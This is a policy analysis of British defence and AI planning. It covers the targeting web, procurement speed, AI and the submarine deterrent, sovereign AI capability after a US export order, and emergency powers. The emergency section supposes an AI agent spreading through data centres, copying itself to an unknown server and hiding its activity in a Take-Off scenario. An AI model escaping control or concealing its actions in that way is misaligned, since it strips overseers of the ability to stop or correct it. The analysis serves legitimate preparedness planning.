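Three outsiders led *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (UK Government, 2025): Lord Robertson, a former NATO secretary general; General Sir Richard Barrons; and Fiona Hill, a foreign policy expert. Ministers accepted all 62 of their recommendations. The reviewers called a shift towards AI and autonomy an "immediate priority" for Britain's conventional forces, mainly because of the war in Ukraine, where drones were killing more people than artillery.

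The main digital project in the 2025 Strategic Defence Review is the targeting web, a network that links "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors" across all the services. A satellite or a ship might spot a target. AI would help interpret the data, and commanders would then choose the best available means of attack, such as an F-35 jet, a drone or a cyber operation. They could act faster and choose from more options because the service that finds a target would no longer have to be the one that hits it. The reviewers wanted a basic version in 2026 and the full web in 2027.

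The cost of the web is unclear. In the UK Government's *Strategic Defence Review oral statement*, the Defence Secretary promised more than £1 billion. A year later, techUK's *DefTech and the DIP* put the allocation at £740 million up to 2030, while Airforce Technology's *In data* put it at nearly £2 billion. The figures would roughly agree if the £740 million came on top of the original sum, but neither article explains the difference.

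Autonomy is the other large theme. The reviewers suggested that crewed vehicles and aircraft should make up 20 per cent of the Army's equipment and control another 40 per cent, consisting of reusable drones and similar machines. The remaining 40 per cent would be shells, missiles and single-use drones. The National Security Strategy put £4 billion into autonomous systems, and the Ministry of Defence's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces* has since announced more than £5 billion over four years.

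The reviewers also wanted the ministry to spend at least 10 per cent of its equipment budget on novel technologies every year. If that budget is the £11 billion a year that the government set aside for front-line equipment, the minimum is about £1.1 billion. Small projects usually lose their funding when a large one runs over budget, and the rule protects new technology from this. It does not require any of the money to go to AI.

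### AGI in the review

The reviewers mentioned AGI twice. In a list of technologies that are changing warfare, they wrote that forecasts of its arrival were "uncertain but shortening, with profound implications for Defence". They defined it in a footnote as AI that, unaided, matches or surpasses people's ability to understand, learn and apply knowledge across a range of situations. Later they argued that better data and digital systems would help in "preparing the ground" for AGI's potential impact.

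This is more than the National Security Strategy offered later the same month. But the reviewers did not explain what the profound implications were, and none of the 62 recommendations mentions AGI. They also did not discuss a sudden jump in AI capability or a loss of control. Their one practical suggestion, to improve data and networks, would be worth following even if AGI never arrived, so it reveals little about what they expected AGI to change.

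Two other parts of the review are relevant, though neither mentions AGI. Earlier reviews had set a fixed design for the armed forces, but the reviewers refused to do so, arguing that the design must keep changing as technology does. They also wrote that their plan could go faster in a crisis. A force built on these principles should cope better with an unexpected development in AI than one committed to a list of equipment for 2035. However, the reviewers had a military crisis in mind, and they named no development in AI that should trigger the faster version.

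In the second passage, on nuclear policy, Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against countries that lack them and keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It reserves the right to review that promise if weapons of mass destruction, or "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact", make it necessary. The wording is broad enough to include an AI-enabled attack, although it does not mention AI.

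The Defence Investment Plan went a little further in June 2026. According to techUK, it gives £100 million to Project Frontier for "preparedness for Transformation AI" (presumably transformative AI), starting with tools to reduce the ministry's own cyber risk. This is the clearest case of British defence money set aside for transformative AI, but it is only about £1 in every £3,000 of the plan, which totals nearly £298 billion over four years (Bahtić, 2026, *UK scaling up for a new kind of warfare*). Starting with cyber security is sensible because the threat is already here, but protection against better hackers would not by itself prepare the ministry for transformative AI.

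### Procurement time and AI time

The reviewers found that the ministry took 6.5 years on average to award a contract worth more than £20 million. At that pace, the process for a contract signed in December 2026 would have started in mid-2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Sir Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser for national security, told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that defence procurement often lags behind the market. He added that the government knows too little about global technological competition, which would make it hard to buy the right thing even if it bought faster.

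The reviewers proposed three routes with much shorter targets. The table compares them with GO-Science's two rates of AI progress on software tasks, a doubling every three months and a doubling every seven months.

| Route | Time to contract | Doublings at the faster rate | Doublings at the slower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past average, over £20 million | 6.5 years | 26 | 11 |
| Major platforms, such as ships | 2 years | 8 | 3.4 |
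| Upgrades | 1 year | 4 | 1.7 |
| Rapid purchase of commercial products | 3 months | 1 | 0.4 |

Neither rate will necessarily continue, and 26 doublings would be an absurd forecast. But the table shows that only the fastest route lets a buyer sign a contract for roughly the AI it originally asked for, and delivery and training still come after that. Taskforce RAID, a new £100 million unit that reports to the head of the armed forces, works in sprints of six to nine months, which is closer to the pace at which the technology changes.

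Ministers promised the plan for autumn 2025 but did not publish it until 30 June 2026. Airforce Technology pointed out that it gives clear funding for four years, whereas the government had spoken of ten.

Some equipment cannot be procured at this speed. MPs voted in July 2016 to build four Dreadnought submarines, which will carry Britain's nuclear missiles. The National Security Strategy gives their cost as £31 billion, plus a £10 billion contingency. The first should go on patrol in the early 2030s, and the reviewers expected the class to start retiring from the mid-2050s. In GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms human experts before the first boat has sailed. Even on much slower forecasts, AGI would arrive during the submarines' working lives. Of the ministry's three timescales, only Global Strategic Trends extends to their retirement.

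The usual answer to the pace of AI is that hardware can take years to develop as long as its software can be updated quickly. The reviewers wanted ships and aircraft with standard connections, so that engineers could replace a sensor or a program without rebuilding the rest. New frigates will have a large open bay for this purpose. The approach works less well for a missile submarine because its safety depends heavily on how quiet its hull, reactor and propulsion are, and engineers cannot easily change those after it is built.

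### AI and the submarine deterrent

Britain's nuclear deterrent works only if no enemy can destroy it first. The navy keeps four missile submarines so that at least one is always at sea. If an attacker could sink that one and hit the others in port, Britain would have no way to retaliate. A country with more submarines on patrol would be harder to disarm, because the attacker would have to find them all at about the same time.

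A submarine hides mainly by being quiet. Underwater microphones also pick up whales, waves and merchant ships, and a faint submarine is hard to tell from these other sounds. AI does this kind of sorting well. Suppose a network of sensors records 10,000 sounds a day and one of them is a submarine. Software that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless sounds would produce about 100 false alarms a day, probably too many for a few aircraft to investigate. Better software that cut that rate to 0.01 per cent would produce about one false alarm a day.

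Faster analysis also shrinks the area to search. A submarine travelling at 5 knots can be anywhere within 120 nautical miles of where it was a day earlier, an area of about 45,000 square nautical miles. If the last sighting is only an hour old, the area is about 80 square nautical miles.

Under the Royal Navy's Atlantic Bastion plan, frigates, aircraft and underwater drones will use AI to listen for Russian submarines in the North Atlantic. The Ministry of Defence should therefore expect other countries to use AI to look for British submarines.

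There are several good replies. AI can only sort the sounds that reach a sensor, and a quiet submarine in deep water may be too far away for any sensor to pick up. NATO can fill its own waters with sensors in peacetime, but a rival would have to do so across the much larger area where a British submarine might be, while NATO navies looked for the equipment and removed it. AI would also help the submarine's crew to plan quieter routes, or to run drones that imitate the sound of a submarine. An attacker would need to be almost certain of success. Russian commanders who were 95 per cent sure of sinking the submarine in time would still face a 1 in 20 chance of nuclear retaliation.

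These replies are convincing for AI that improves existing sensors. They are weaker if AI research produces a new kind of sensor, for example one that detects the disturbance a submarine leaves in the water from much further away than is possible now. Nobody can rule this out for a class of submarine that will serve into the 2050s. The deterrent could also suffer if ministers wrongly came to believe during a crisis that an enemy had found the submarine, because they would be under pressure to act before they lost it. Mitre warned about this kind of instability.

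A submarine on patrol transmits as little as possible and has no ordinary internet connection, so a cyber attacker would have to get in earlier, through a supplier, a shipyard or a software update in port. The attacker could also target the system on land that sends orders to the submarine. An AI that found software flaws faster than any human team would make all of these attacks easier. The reviewers described the cyber risk in the ministry's older systems as "intolerable", although they were writing about defence as a whole rather than the nuclear force.

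Cutting communications would not be enough to disarm Britain, because each prime minister leaves sealed instructions on the submarines for commanders to follow if the government has been destroyed. Defenders can also use the same AI to find flaws first, but this helps only if they can fix them, and a submarine that is away for months may have to wait until it returns for a fix. The review's main organisational response was a new command to coordinate cyber and electromagnetic operations. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The UK Strategic Defence Review (SDR), cyber and British warfare* called this necessary but found that it left open the central questions about how Britain would use its cyber power. It was more positive about the targeting web.

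Cyber attack looks like the more urgent of the two dangers. AI systems were already breaking into real companies' networks in 2026, whereas tracking a quiet submarine across an ocean would take a vast sensor network as well as better AI. The reviewers discussed AI as a way to find enemy submarines but not as a threat to Britain's own. They recommended that ministers begin defining Dreadnought's successor before the next election, and that work would be a natural time to ask whether submarines will still be able to hide in the 2060s.

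### Frontier AI developed abroad

The reviewers saw American technology mainly as an opportunity and wanted to work more closely with the United States on AI and autonomy. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, has since been more guarded. In a written answer to the Labour MP Chris Bloore, which Allison reported in the UK Defence Journal, Pollard said the concentration of AI development in "a small number of overseas jurisdictions" raises challenges. He said the government has to balance getting the capabilities it wants against "the assurance and freedom of action we need".

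Assurance here means confidence that a system will behave as expected, which is harder to establish when a foreign company trained the model and controls what outsiders can inspect. Freedom of action means being able to use the system when the supplier or its government would rather Britain did not. Both matter more as AI moves from office work into the targeting web. If a foreign model helped to choose targets and its owner withdrew access during a war, commanders would lose some of the speed the web was built to provide.

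Britain has had a similar dependence for decades, because its nuclear deterrent relies on American missiles under a 1963 agreement. But that agreement is between governments, whereas AI systems need new versions from private companies every few months. Pollard's answer was to cooperate with trusted allies, engage with industry, and invest in British skills and capability. He did not say which AI systems the armed forces must be able to run without anyone else's permission.

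## Reliance on foreign AI and the plan for sovereign capability

The strongest AI models come from American companies, so the US government can decide whether people in Britain may use them. It first used that power in June 2026. Rapid progress would make this dependence more dangerous, because a delay of a few months would leave Britain much further behind, and banks, hospitals and the armed forces would by then rely on the technology. In response, the British government wants a baseline of "sovereign" capability at home, and strengths in a few parts of the supply chain that its allies cannot do without.

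### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released two models on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5 went to about 50 trusted organisations, some of which used it to find and repair software flaws. That Friday, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic thought the flaw was minor but complied. Key (2026) wrote in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that the company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond, and that it switched both models off for everyone because separating foreigners from Americans would have been too complex.

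Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that a source close to President Trump had told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. AISI, whose access to models is disputed, had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*, but Britain still got no exemption. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and MeriTalk reported that Fable 5 would be available worldwide again the next day.

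The order did little damage in Britain because Fable 5 was only a few days old and Anthropic's earlier models stayed available, but it changed the government's planning. By August, officials were urgently assessing how much a US block on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI would harm the economy and cyber security, according to Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, which relayed a Financial Times report. A government source told the newspaper that losing access "even for a few weeks" would hurt the economy.

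### Kendall's speech

Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, gave the fullest account of the government's approach in a speech at RUSI on 28 April 2026, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026). She said that some countries want to build the entire AI "stack" themselves, from energy and chips to data centres, models and applications, but that Britain would not, and would keep using the best foreign technology. She defined "AI sovereignty" as being less dependent on others and more resilient in areas of national strategic importance.

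Kendall argued that a country gets leverage by being "a keystone in the global tech architecture". The government would therefore back more British AI companies in fields where Britain is already strong, and work more closely with other middle powers, including on standards for using AI. DSIT's official summary, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, put the aim more strongly, saying Britain should do a few things so crucial "that we can never be cut out". The American order came less than seven weeks later.

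Kendall said in the speech that AI's capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before, and that by the end of 2027 AI could do in hours what takes software engineers weeks. She said five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier. She concluded that Britain should move faster, and called proposals to pause AI development "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests.

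### What "sovereign" should mean

National capability is one of the National Security Strategy's three AI pillars. The strategy aimed for a baseline in frontier technologies such as AI and quantum computing but did not specify it. In November 2025 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy asked two computer scientists what the baseline should be.

Sir Anthony Finkelstein thought the government should start from threat scenarios, rather than a list of technologies, and work out what Britain would need in each. He called the minimum "knowledge sovereignty", meaning enough scientific understanding to be a smart customer, check supply chains and, if necessary, start building a capability from scratch. He did not think Britain needed a baseline capacity in every underlying technology. He was more worried about skills, because nobody had audited which ones the country lacked.

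Sir Nigel Shadbolt's definition put more weight on control. A country with sovereign AI capability can develop, own or host systems and can also "understand, test and govern them", for instance by finding out whether a model can deceive. By this definition, AISI is as much a sovereign asset as a supercomputer is. He also wanted Britain to consider each layer of the stack separately. He thought the country too readily assumed it could not innovate in chip design, and he recommended studying how China and Switzerland had approached building their own models.

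He also feared that the "siren call" of large amounts of computing power would lead ministers to give foreign companies access to Britain's unusually good health, social care and education data for far too little in return. If data is one of the things that allies and companies need from Britain, such deals would reduce the leverage that Kendall wanted to build.

Both witnesses wanted any list of sovereign capabilities to change continually. This partly supports the ministers who later refused to publish a list because it would date quickly. But Liam Byrne, an MP on the Committee, pointed out that private investors will pay for much of this capability and need to know what the government wants. When he asked who was in charge of the list, Shadbolt replied that no single department was. The government could address both concerns by listing the functions that must keep working rather than the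 technologies. For example, it could commit to ensuring that hospitals and cyber defenders can work for six months without American AI. Investors would learn a good deal from such a commitment, and it would not date quickly or need to reveal which systems were weakest.

### Computing power

The government's most measurable aim is to expand sovereign computing power at least twentyfold by 2030. Ministers accepted this target in January 2025, in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response*, and the government later committed up to £2 billion to public computing over the same period. The public computers form the AI Research Resource, which researchers and start-ups can use for free.

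Officials measure this capacity in exaflops, where one exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. According to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), capacity rose from 2 exaflops in 2024 to 21 in 2025, the year the Isambard-AI supercomputer opened in Bristol. The target for 2030 is 420 exaflops, twenty times the 2025 figure.

That is a large increase for British researchers but small compared with what a leading company plans to build. The law firm Macfarlanes puts Microsoft's AI building programme in Britain at £22 billion, eleven times the public sum. At the same computing power per pound, that would buy about 4,600 exaflops. The conversion is rough, since the two budgets cover different things and Microsoft would rent much of its capacity to British customers. But Britain is only one of Microsoft's markets, so the company's worldwide plans are larger.

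To attract this private investment, the government has designated five AI Growth Zones: Oxfordshire, North Wales, South Wales, the North East and Lanarkshire. The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) reports a government estimate that the country needs 6 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, around three times the capacity of all its data centres today. Baker McKenzie (2026) cites a forecast of about 220 gigawatts worldwide by then, so Britain would have less than 3 per cent of the total even if it built all 6 gigawatts.

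A data centre in Lanarkshire is also not necessarily under British control. The Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, warned in January 2026 that American cloud companies must obey American law wherever their buildings are. The zones would not have kept Fable 5 running, because when Anthropic withdrew its models in June, they disappeared from the large cloud services as well. The zones do protect Britain from a cut undersea cable or a foreign shortage of capacity, and they bring jobs and tax revenue.

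### Companies and chips

The Sovereign AI Unit works more like an investor than a government department, buying stakes in British AI companies through a fund of up to £500 million that Kendall launched in April 2026. It can also give these companies free computing time on the national supercomputers, visa decisions within one working day and a route to government contracts. One early investment was in Ineffable Intelligence, whose founder, David Silver, was a leading scientist at DeepMind.

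The UK government launched a separate hardware programme in June. Kendall wrote in its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) that Britain would not try to copy every part of the global supply chain. The plan concentrates on areas such as chip design and photonics, which uses light to move data, and it brings together more than £1.1 billion of public and private money. Of this, £750 million is for one supercomputer that will combine several types of chip. The government will spend £400 million of that on specialised chips, including £150 million for new designs that run trained models efficiently. British start-ups can compete for these orders. The purchase guarantees a customer for unproven chips, and young chip companies often find it harder to get a customer than a grant.

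The rest includes £120 million for developing hardware, £80 million for skills and £18 million for hardware security. Up to £150 million from the British Business Bank will go into a venture fund that Playground Global, an American investor, will run from its first office outside the United States.

### Delivery by late 2026

In January 2026 the government reported that it had met 38 of the 50 commitments in its AI action plan. Many of those 38 were decisions rather than finished projects. For instance, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) credits the Growth Zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, but lists moving them "from designation to delivery" as remaining work.

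The public supercomputers are the clearest success. Isambard-AI has 5,400 advanced chips, and in June Cambridge opened Zenith, which cost £36 million and is about six times as powerful as the machine it replaced. Hazell (2026), who works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, wrote in *UK Sovereign AI* that one start-up was running models on it at 90 to 95 per cent below the cost of other leading providers. The £750 million supercomputer is not due to start operating until 2030.

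The growth of private data centres is more doubtful. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* (2026) found in April that the 6-gigawatt target was out of reach unless operators sped up. A more optimistic government-commissioned analysis estimated a month later that British capacity could grow by 3.3 to 6.3 gigawatts by 2030, according to Building's *Cost model*. Most existing data centres were not designed for AI, so meeting the target would require growth near the top of that range, nearly all of it for AI.

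Electricity is the main obstacle. In October, Microsoft pulled out of a planned £2 billion data centre at Loughton in Essex, reportedly because the site might not have enough power until the early to mid-2030s. Burnham's government responded that month with a Data Centre Covenant. Developers that meet tests on energy costs, local communities, the environment, jobs and security may get help to reach the front of the queue for a grid connection. Ministers have not yet defined which data centres count as "strategic" and so qualify.

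The Sovereign AI Unit has continued to invest, joining a funding round on 11 November for Fractile, a chip designer in London and Bristol (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*). The October Budget had given the fund another £60 million for AI in industry and robotics. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), this brought the total for sovereign AI to £140 million, compared with more than £415 million for AI security.

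### A change in how AI works

Much of this spending makes more sense if today's method of building AI does not last. Developers have made most recent progress by scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Britain cannot win that contest. In April 2026 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, published a study of what might follow scaling. Horton (2026) reported in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* that the study examined 15 emerging approaches, including new model designs, other ways of training and new kinds of hardware. CETaS expected progress to come from combining several of them rather than from one breakthrough. It also warned that the success of current methods may hide the promise of newer ones, because developers keep optimising existing systems.

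CETaS made four main recommendations:

- The government should watch for new approaches and set up a permanent team, drawn from several disciplines, to assess AI for national security.
- Britain needs people who can engineer very large models, people whose skills transfer between methods, and specialists in neglected fields.
- Researchers need secure places to test advanced systems, and shared access to experimental hardware.
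- Important industries and public services should adopt AI faster.

The first recommendation resembles Finkelstein's request for better analysis of foreign technology, and it would cost little compared with a supercomputer. The government has already acted on part of the third, through a laboratory where start-ups can test new AI hardware. Its investments in Fractile and Ineffable Intelligence are also bets that the technology will change. Ineffable is working on AI that learns for itself, and if that approach overtook scaling, Britain would own a share of a leading company.

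CETaS's own findings give reason to doubt how much a new paradigm would help Britain. It concluded that access to large amounts of computing power would still separate leading countries from the rest. It also expected AI to automate AI research, which would let laboratories explore many more ideas at once. The companies best able to do that already have the strongest models and the most chips, and they might reproduce a British start-up's better method within months. A new paradigm would therefore help Britain most if it arrived before AI research was largely automated, or if it depended on something hard to copy, such as specialised hardware or private data.

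### Three tests of access

The strategy works well when access is normal. British organisations can buy the best models, and most of the benefit of AI comes from using it. Oliver Ilott, a senior official in the science department, said in June that he wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models. But every successful deployment makes losing access later more damaging. Only one of the government's 12 key technology suppliers is based in the UK, according to techUK.

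The second possibility is that American users get each new model several months before British users, as in GO-Science's Take-Off scenario. At GO-Science's faster rate of progress, a doubling every three months, a six-month delay would leave British companies with systems that manage software tasks only a quarter as long as those American systems can manage. At its slower rate, the tasks would be a little over half as long. A law firm could tolerate the delay, but it would matter more for cyber defence, because American defenders could search their own networks with the new model while British defenders waited. Britain would still benefit when American companies repaired software that both countries use, but nobody would be using the new model to check systems found only in Britain.

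The June order was in effect a short delay. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, found it somewhat encouraging that Anthropic could not exclude foreigners without withdrawing Fable 5 from Americans too. An order is hard to repeat if it makes American companies lose domestic customers. This protection may not last, because a company that expects another order has good reason to build a way to check nationality. Martin also warned that the United States could use access as leverage.

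British-made models could help if Britain's access to new American models were delayed. Cosine, a company in the Sovereign AI programme, is training a coding model called Lumen Sovereign, which it plans to deliver in late 2026. Its partners include BT, Lloyds, NatWest and BAE Systems. The model would be useful if it were better than the newest American model Britain could still get, even if it did not equal the best one.

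The hardest test of sovereign capability would be losing access to American AI in a crisis. If the US government blocked every American model and cloud service during a dispute, Britain would keep its own supercomputers, any British models, and whatever open-weight models it had already downloaded. But Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips, and Dell built Zenith with AMD, so these machines are largely American. They would keep running, but replacement parts could become scarce. Isambard-AI's 5,400 chips could not meet the whole economy's demand for AI, so ministers would have to decide whether hospitals, cyber defenders or the armed forces got priority. The new supercomputer would not be available until 2030, a year after AI overtakes experts in Take-Off.

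An American government would face serious consequences for cutting off an ally so completely, and it may never happen. Even so, of the three conditions, this is the one a baseline is meant to cover, and current plans do the least to prepare for it. Britain could improve its position without matching American spending by keeping tested copies of good open-weight models, reserving part of the public computing supply for emergencies and making sure essential services can switch between suppliers.

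### Whether the sums are large enough

Many British technology companies think the programme is far too small. *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reported that executives from BT, Leonardo, HPE and other firms wrote to Burnham in September 2026 asking for more than £20 billion over five years and a Sovereign AI Capability Plan within 90 days. Cosine organised the letter and would probably benefit from the money. But techUK, which welcomed much of the Budget, also called the sovereign AI funding "modest" by global standards. According to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), UKAI, a trade body for British AI firms, warned that the country risked "becoming a vassal state". *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran, 2026) argued that Britain cannot rely on its allies and must build a full technology stack.

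Fractile's funding round supports the complaint. The company raised more than £500 million in November, about as much as the original Sovereign AI Fund has for the whole country. Its other backers include CapitalG, an investment arm of Google's parent company. A small public stake can help a company grow in Britain, but it does not give ministers control over who buys the company's chips.

Ministers reply that they are not trying to match American spending. Kendall said in January that Britain "shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" on data centres, as quoted in The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. Hazell pointed out that neither superpower owns every layer of the AI stack. After the June order, Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that the aim was to offer "technologies that no one else can do without", according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension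 of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. The best British example is Arm, whose designs are in almost every smartphone and many advanced AI chips.

The £20 billion over five years that critics in the industry propose is less than Microsoft alone plans to spend in Britain, so Britain would still depend on foreign models for its most demanding work. This makes the case for building selected strengths persuasive as industrial policy. The larger sum could, however, pay for much more emergency capacity.

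Leverage is less convincing as protection against losing access. It works only if the other side cannot replace what Britain supplies, and if ministers are able and willing to withhold it. Arm, a commercial company, would lose sales and customers' trust if the government blocked its exports, and American officials know this. Britain already had Arm, AISI and a close intelligence alliance in June 2026, and the White House still refused an exemption. One refusal over a weekend does not prove that leverage is useless, particularly as the order applied to every foreign country and lasted less than three weeks. But a supplier usually exerts influence through slow negotiation, and in a crisis Britain might need a working system the same day.

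## Preparing for an AI emergency

A severe AI incident might look at first like an ordinary IT failure. Hospital records and card payments might fail hours before officials suspect that an AI agent is spreading through the data centres behind both. Officials would then have to keep essential services going, find out from the developer what the agent can do, and get somebody to stop it. Britain has long-standing arrangements for the first task, but to question the developer or stop the agent, ministers would depend largely on the company's goodwill or on a general emergency law that no government has ever used.

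### The Civil Contingencies Act 2004

That law is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Part 1, on local preparation, requires the emergency services and other "Category 1" responders to assess risks and plan for them. It also requires "Category 2" responders, such as utility companies and transport operators, to cooperate and share information. Part 2 allows ministers to make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, before Parliament has debated them.

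An emergency in this sense is an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare covers only death, illness, injury, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel, or to communications, transport or health services. The event can happen abroad, so a failure in an American data centre could count if it threatened one of these harms in the UK.

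In the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), officials call the conditions for using Part 2 a "triple lock":

- An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
- New rules are urgently necessary to prevent, control or limit some effect of it.
- The rules are appropriate and proportionate to that effect.

New rules can count as necessary even where a suitable law exists, if relying on that law would risk serious delay or might not work well enough.

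The King normally makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice. If waiting for that could cause serious damage, the Prime Minister, a Secretary of State or a Treasury commissioner can make them alone. If Parliament is in recess, it has to return within five days. The regulations lapse seven days after Parliament receives them unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, although ministers can then make new ones.

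Within those limits, emergency regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can. They can let officials seize or destroy property, ban particular activities, set aside other laws and give binding orders by word of mouth. The regulations cannot force anyone into military service, forbid a strike or amend the Human Rights Act.

### An AI incident under the Act

If an AI agent disrupted hospitals and payments, the emergency would satisfy the triple lock fairly easily, since the list includes both health services and the supply of money. A minister could order a British data centre to disconnect certain servers, or an AI company's London office to hand over technical records, and could make refusal a criminal offence.

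Other AI dangers fit the definition less well. Only war and terrorism count as threats to security, and an AI system that escapes its developer's control is neither. Suppose AISI learned that a dangerous model had copied itself to an unknown server but had not yet harmed anyone. Ministers could argue that the escape was an emergency because it "may cause" one of the listed harms, but they would need evidence that the damage was likely to be serious. They would have little evidence in GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, because the AI hides what it is doing. Mass unemployment would probably not qualify as an emergency unless it led to something on the list, such as homelessness.

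The Act also works better for an emergency in a particular place, such as a flood, than for one caused by software running on servers in several countries. Regulations must name the parts of the UK they cover, and ministers must appoint a coordinator for each nation or English region affected. Officials would gain power over people and equipment in Britain but would have no practical way to make an American company switch off servers in America. The maximum prison sentence for disobeying is three months, which might not deter executives abroad.

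A more basic problem is that nobody has prepared to use Part 2 for AI. The Cabinet Office describes Part 2 as a last resort and tells planners not to assume it will be available. Governments usually rely on laws for particular kinds of emergency, such as disruption to energy or water supplies. Parliament has examined those laws in advance, and the people who must obey them know what they contain. No such law exists for AI, so officials would have to work out during the crisis which orders to give, to whom, and how to word them.

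The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that ministers review Part 2 and consider using it early in a serious emergency, until Parliament can pass more specific legislation. That could suit an AI crisis, since nobody can predict its details. The Cabinet Office consulted on the whole Act from July to October 2026, ahead of a review in 2027, but its questions about emergency powers do not mention AI. It also asked whether more organisations should become official responders, and AI developers and large cloud companies would be obvious candidates.

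### The case for new powers

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that studies extreme risks, argued for a dedicated law in *Preparing for AI security incidents* in September 2025. Its central claim is that the government lacks the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and relies on voluntary commitments that are "imperfect and fragile", according to Gevao's summary in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon. CLTR wanted the government's long-delayed AI bill to require AI companies to report serious incidents, and to let ministers demand information from the companies, direct what they do, and restrict access to a model.

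The report's author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, told TIME that ministers who needed action within hours in a crisis might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything". His 34 proposals also included regular exercises. CLTR modelled its framework on British planning for biological threats, with separate aims for anticipating, preventing, preparing for and responding to incidents. It wanted a national AI Security Strategy to match the biological one.

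The claim that ministers lack the powers is too strong if taken literally, because Part 2 could authorise most of what CLTR wants. The claim is much more convincing when applied to information. Officials may need a company's records to find out whether there is an emergency, but Part 2 does not let them demand the records until they are satisfied that there is one. A separate power to ask questions at any time would solve this and would be far less drastic than a power to shut something down.

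The power to restrict a model would probably achieve less than it appears to. When the US Commerce Department issued its order to Anthropic in June 2026, it had jurisdiction over the company, which switched off two models. A similar British order might stop people in Britain from using an American model. This would help if British hospitals were running a model that had become dangerous, but it would not stop criminals abroad from using the model to attack those hospitals. To stop them, Britain would still need the company or the US government to cooperate.

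CLTR's approach also has a drawback. Shaffer Shane advised against regulating the models themselves, partly to avoid a quarrel with Washington and to keep the economic benefits, and accepted that more dangerous models would therefore be in wider use than he would like. People who think a single loss of control could be irreversible will consider emergency powers a poor substitute for prevention.

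### Laws, bills and promises

A year later, ministers had adopted none of these emergency powers. Their general plan for crises is the Resilience Action Plan of 2025. In its July 2026 update, the Cabinet Office reported that it had introduced five Chief Resilience Officers to strengthen leadership in some of the local partnerships that plan for disasters. These partnerships cannot give orders to their members, and officials designed them in 2004 mainly for short, local incidents. In an AI emergency, they would be useful for finding generators and moving patients, but they could do nothing about the cause. According to MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office also warned in the update that frontier AI had increased the speed and scale of cyber attacks, and promised a National Cyber Action Plan in response.

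On 12 October 2026, Narayan, the AI minister, announced a package aimed more directly at AI. He said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyber attack like a recent one on Australian healthcare. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reported that two pilot projects in the package had already helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems, and that ministers would extend them. AISI was also testing the newest models and, ITPro reported, once again had access to major American models before their release.

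The legal part of the package was much vaguer. Ministers would look at stronger protections and at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, told ITPro that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that any reporting duty might fall only on operators of essential services harmed by an AI system, not on the system's developer. Her criticism of the legal measures is fair, but it does not apply to the pilots. A duty on victims alone would also delay reports, because a developer can know about a near miss that no victim notices.

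The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is further along, having reached the House of Lords after more than five years in development. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the bill would require serious cyber incidents to be reported within 24 hours and extend regulation to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. In October, peers defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of the legislation and for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security.

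The Lords National Resilience Committee thought the bill was too narrow. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reported that the Committee found Britain "underprepared" for potentially catastrophic risks. An official from the Government Cyber Unit told the Committee that the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience", yet the bill excludes most of the public sector. Ministers now plan an amendment requiring a review of whether to include government services.

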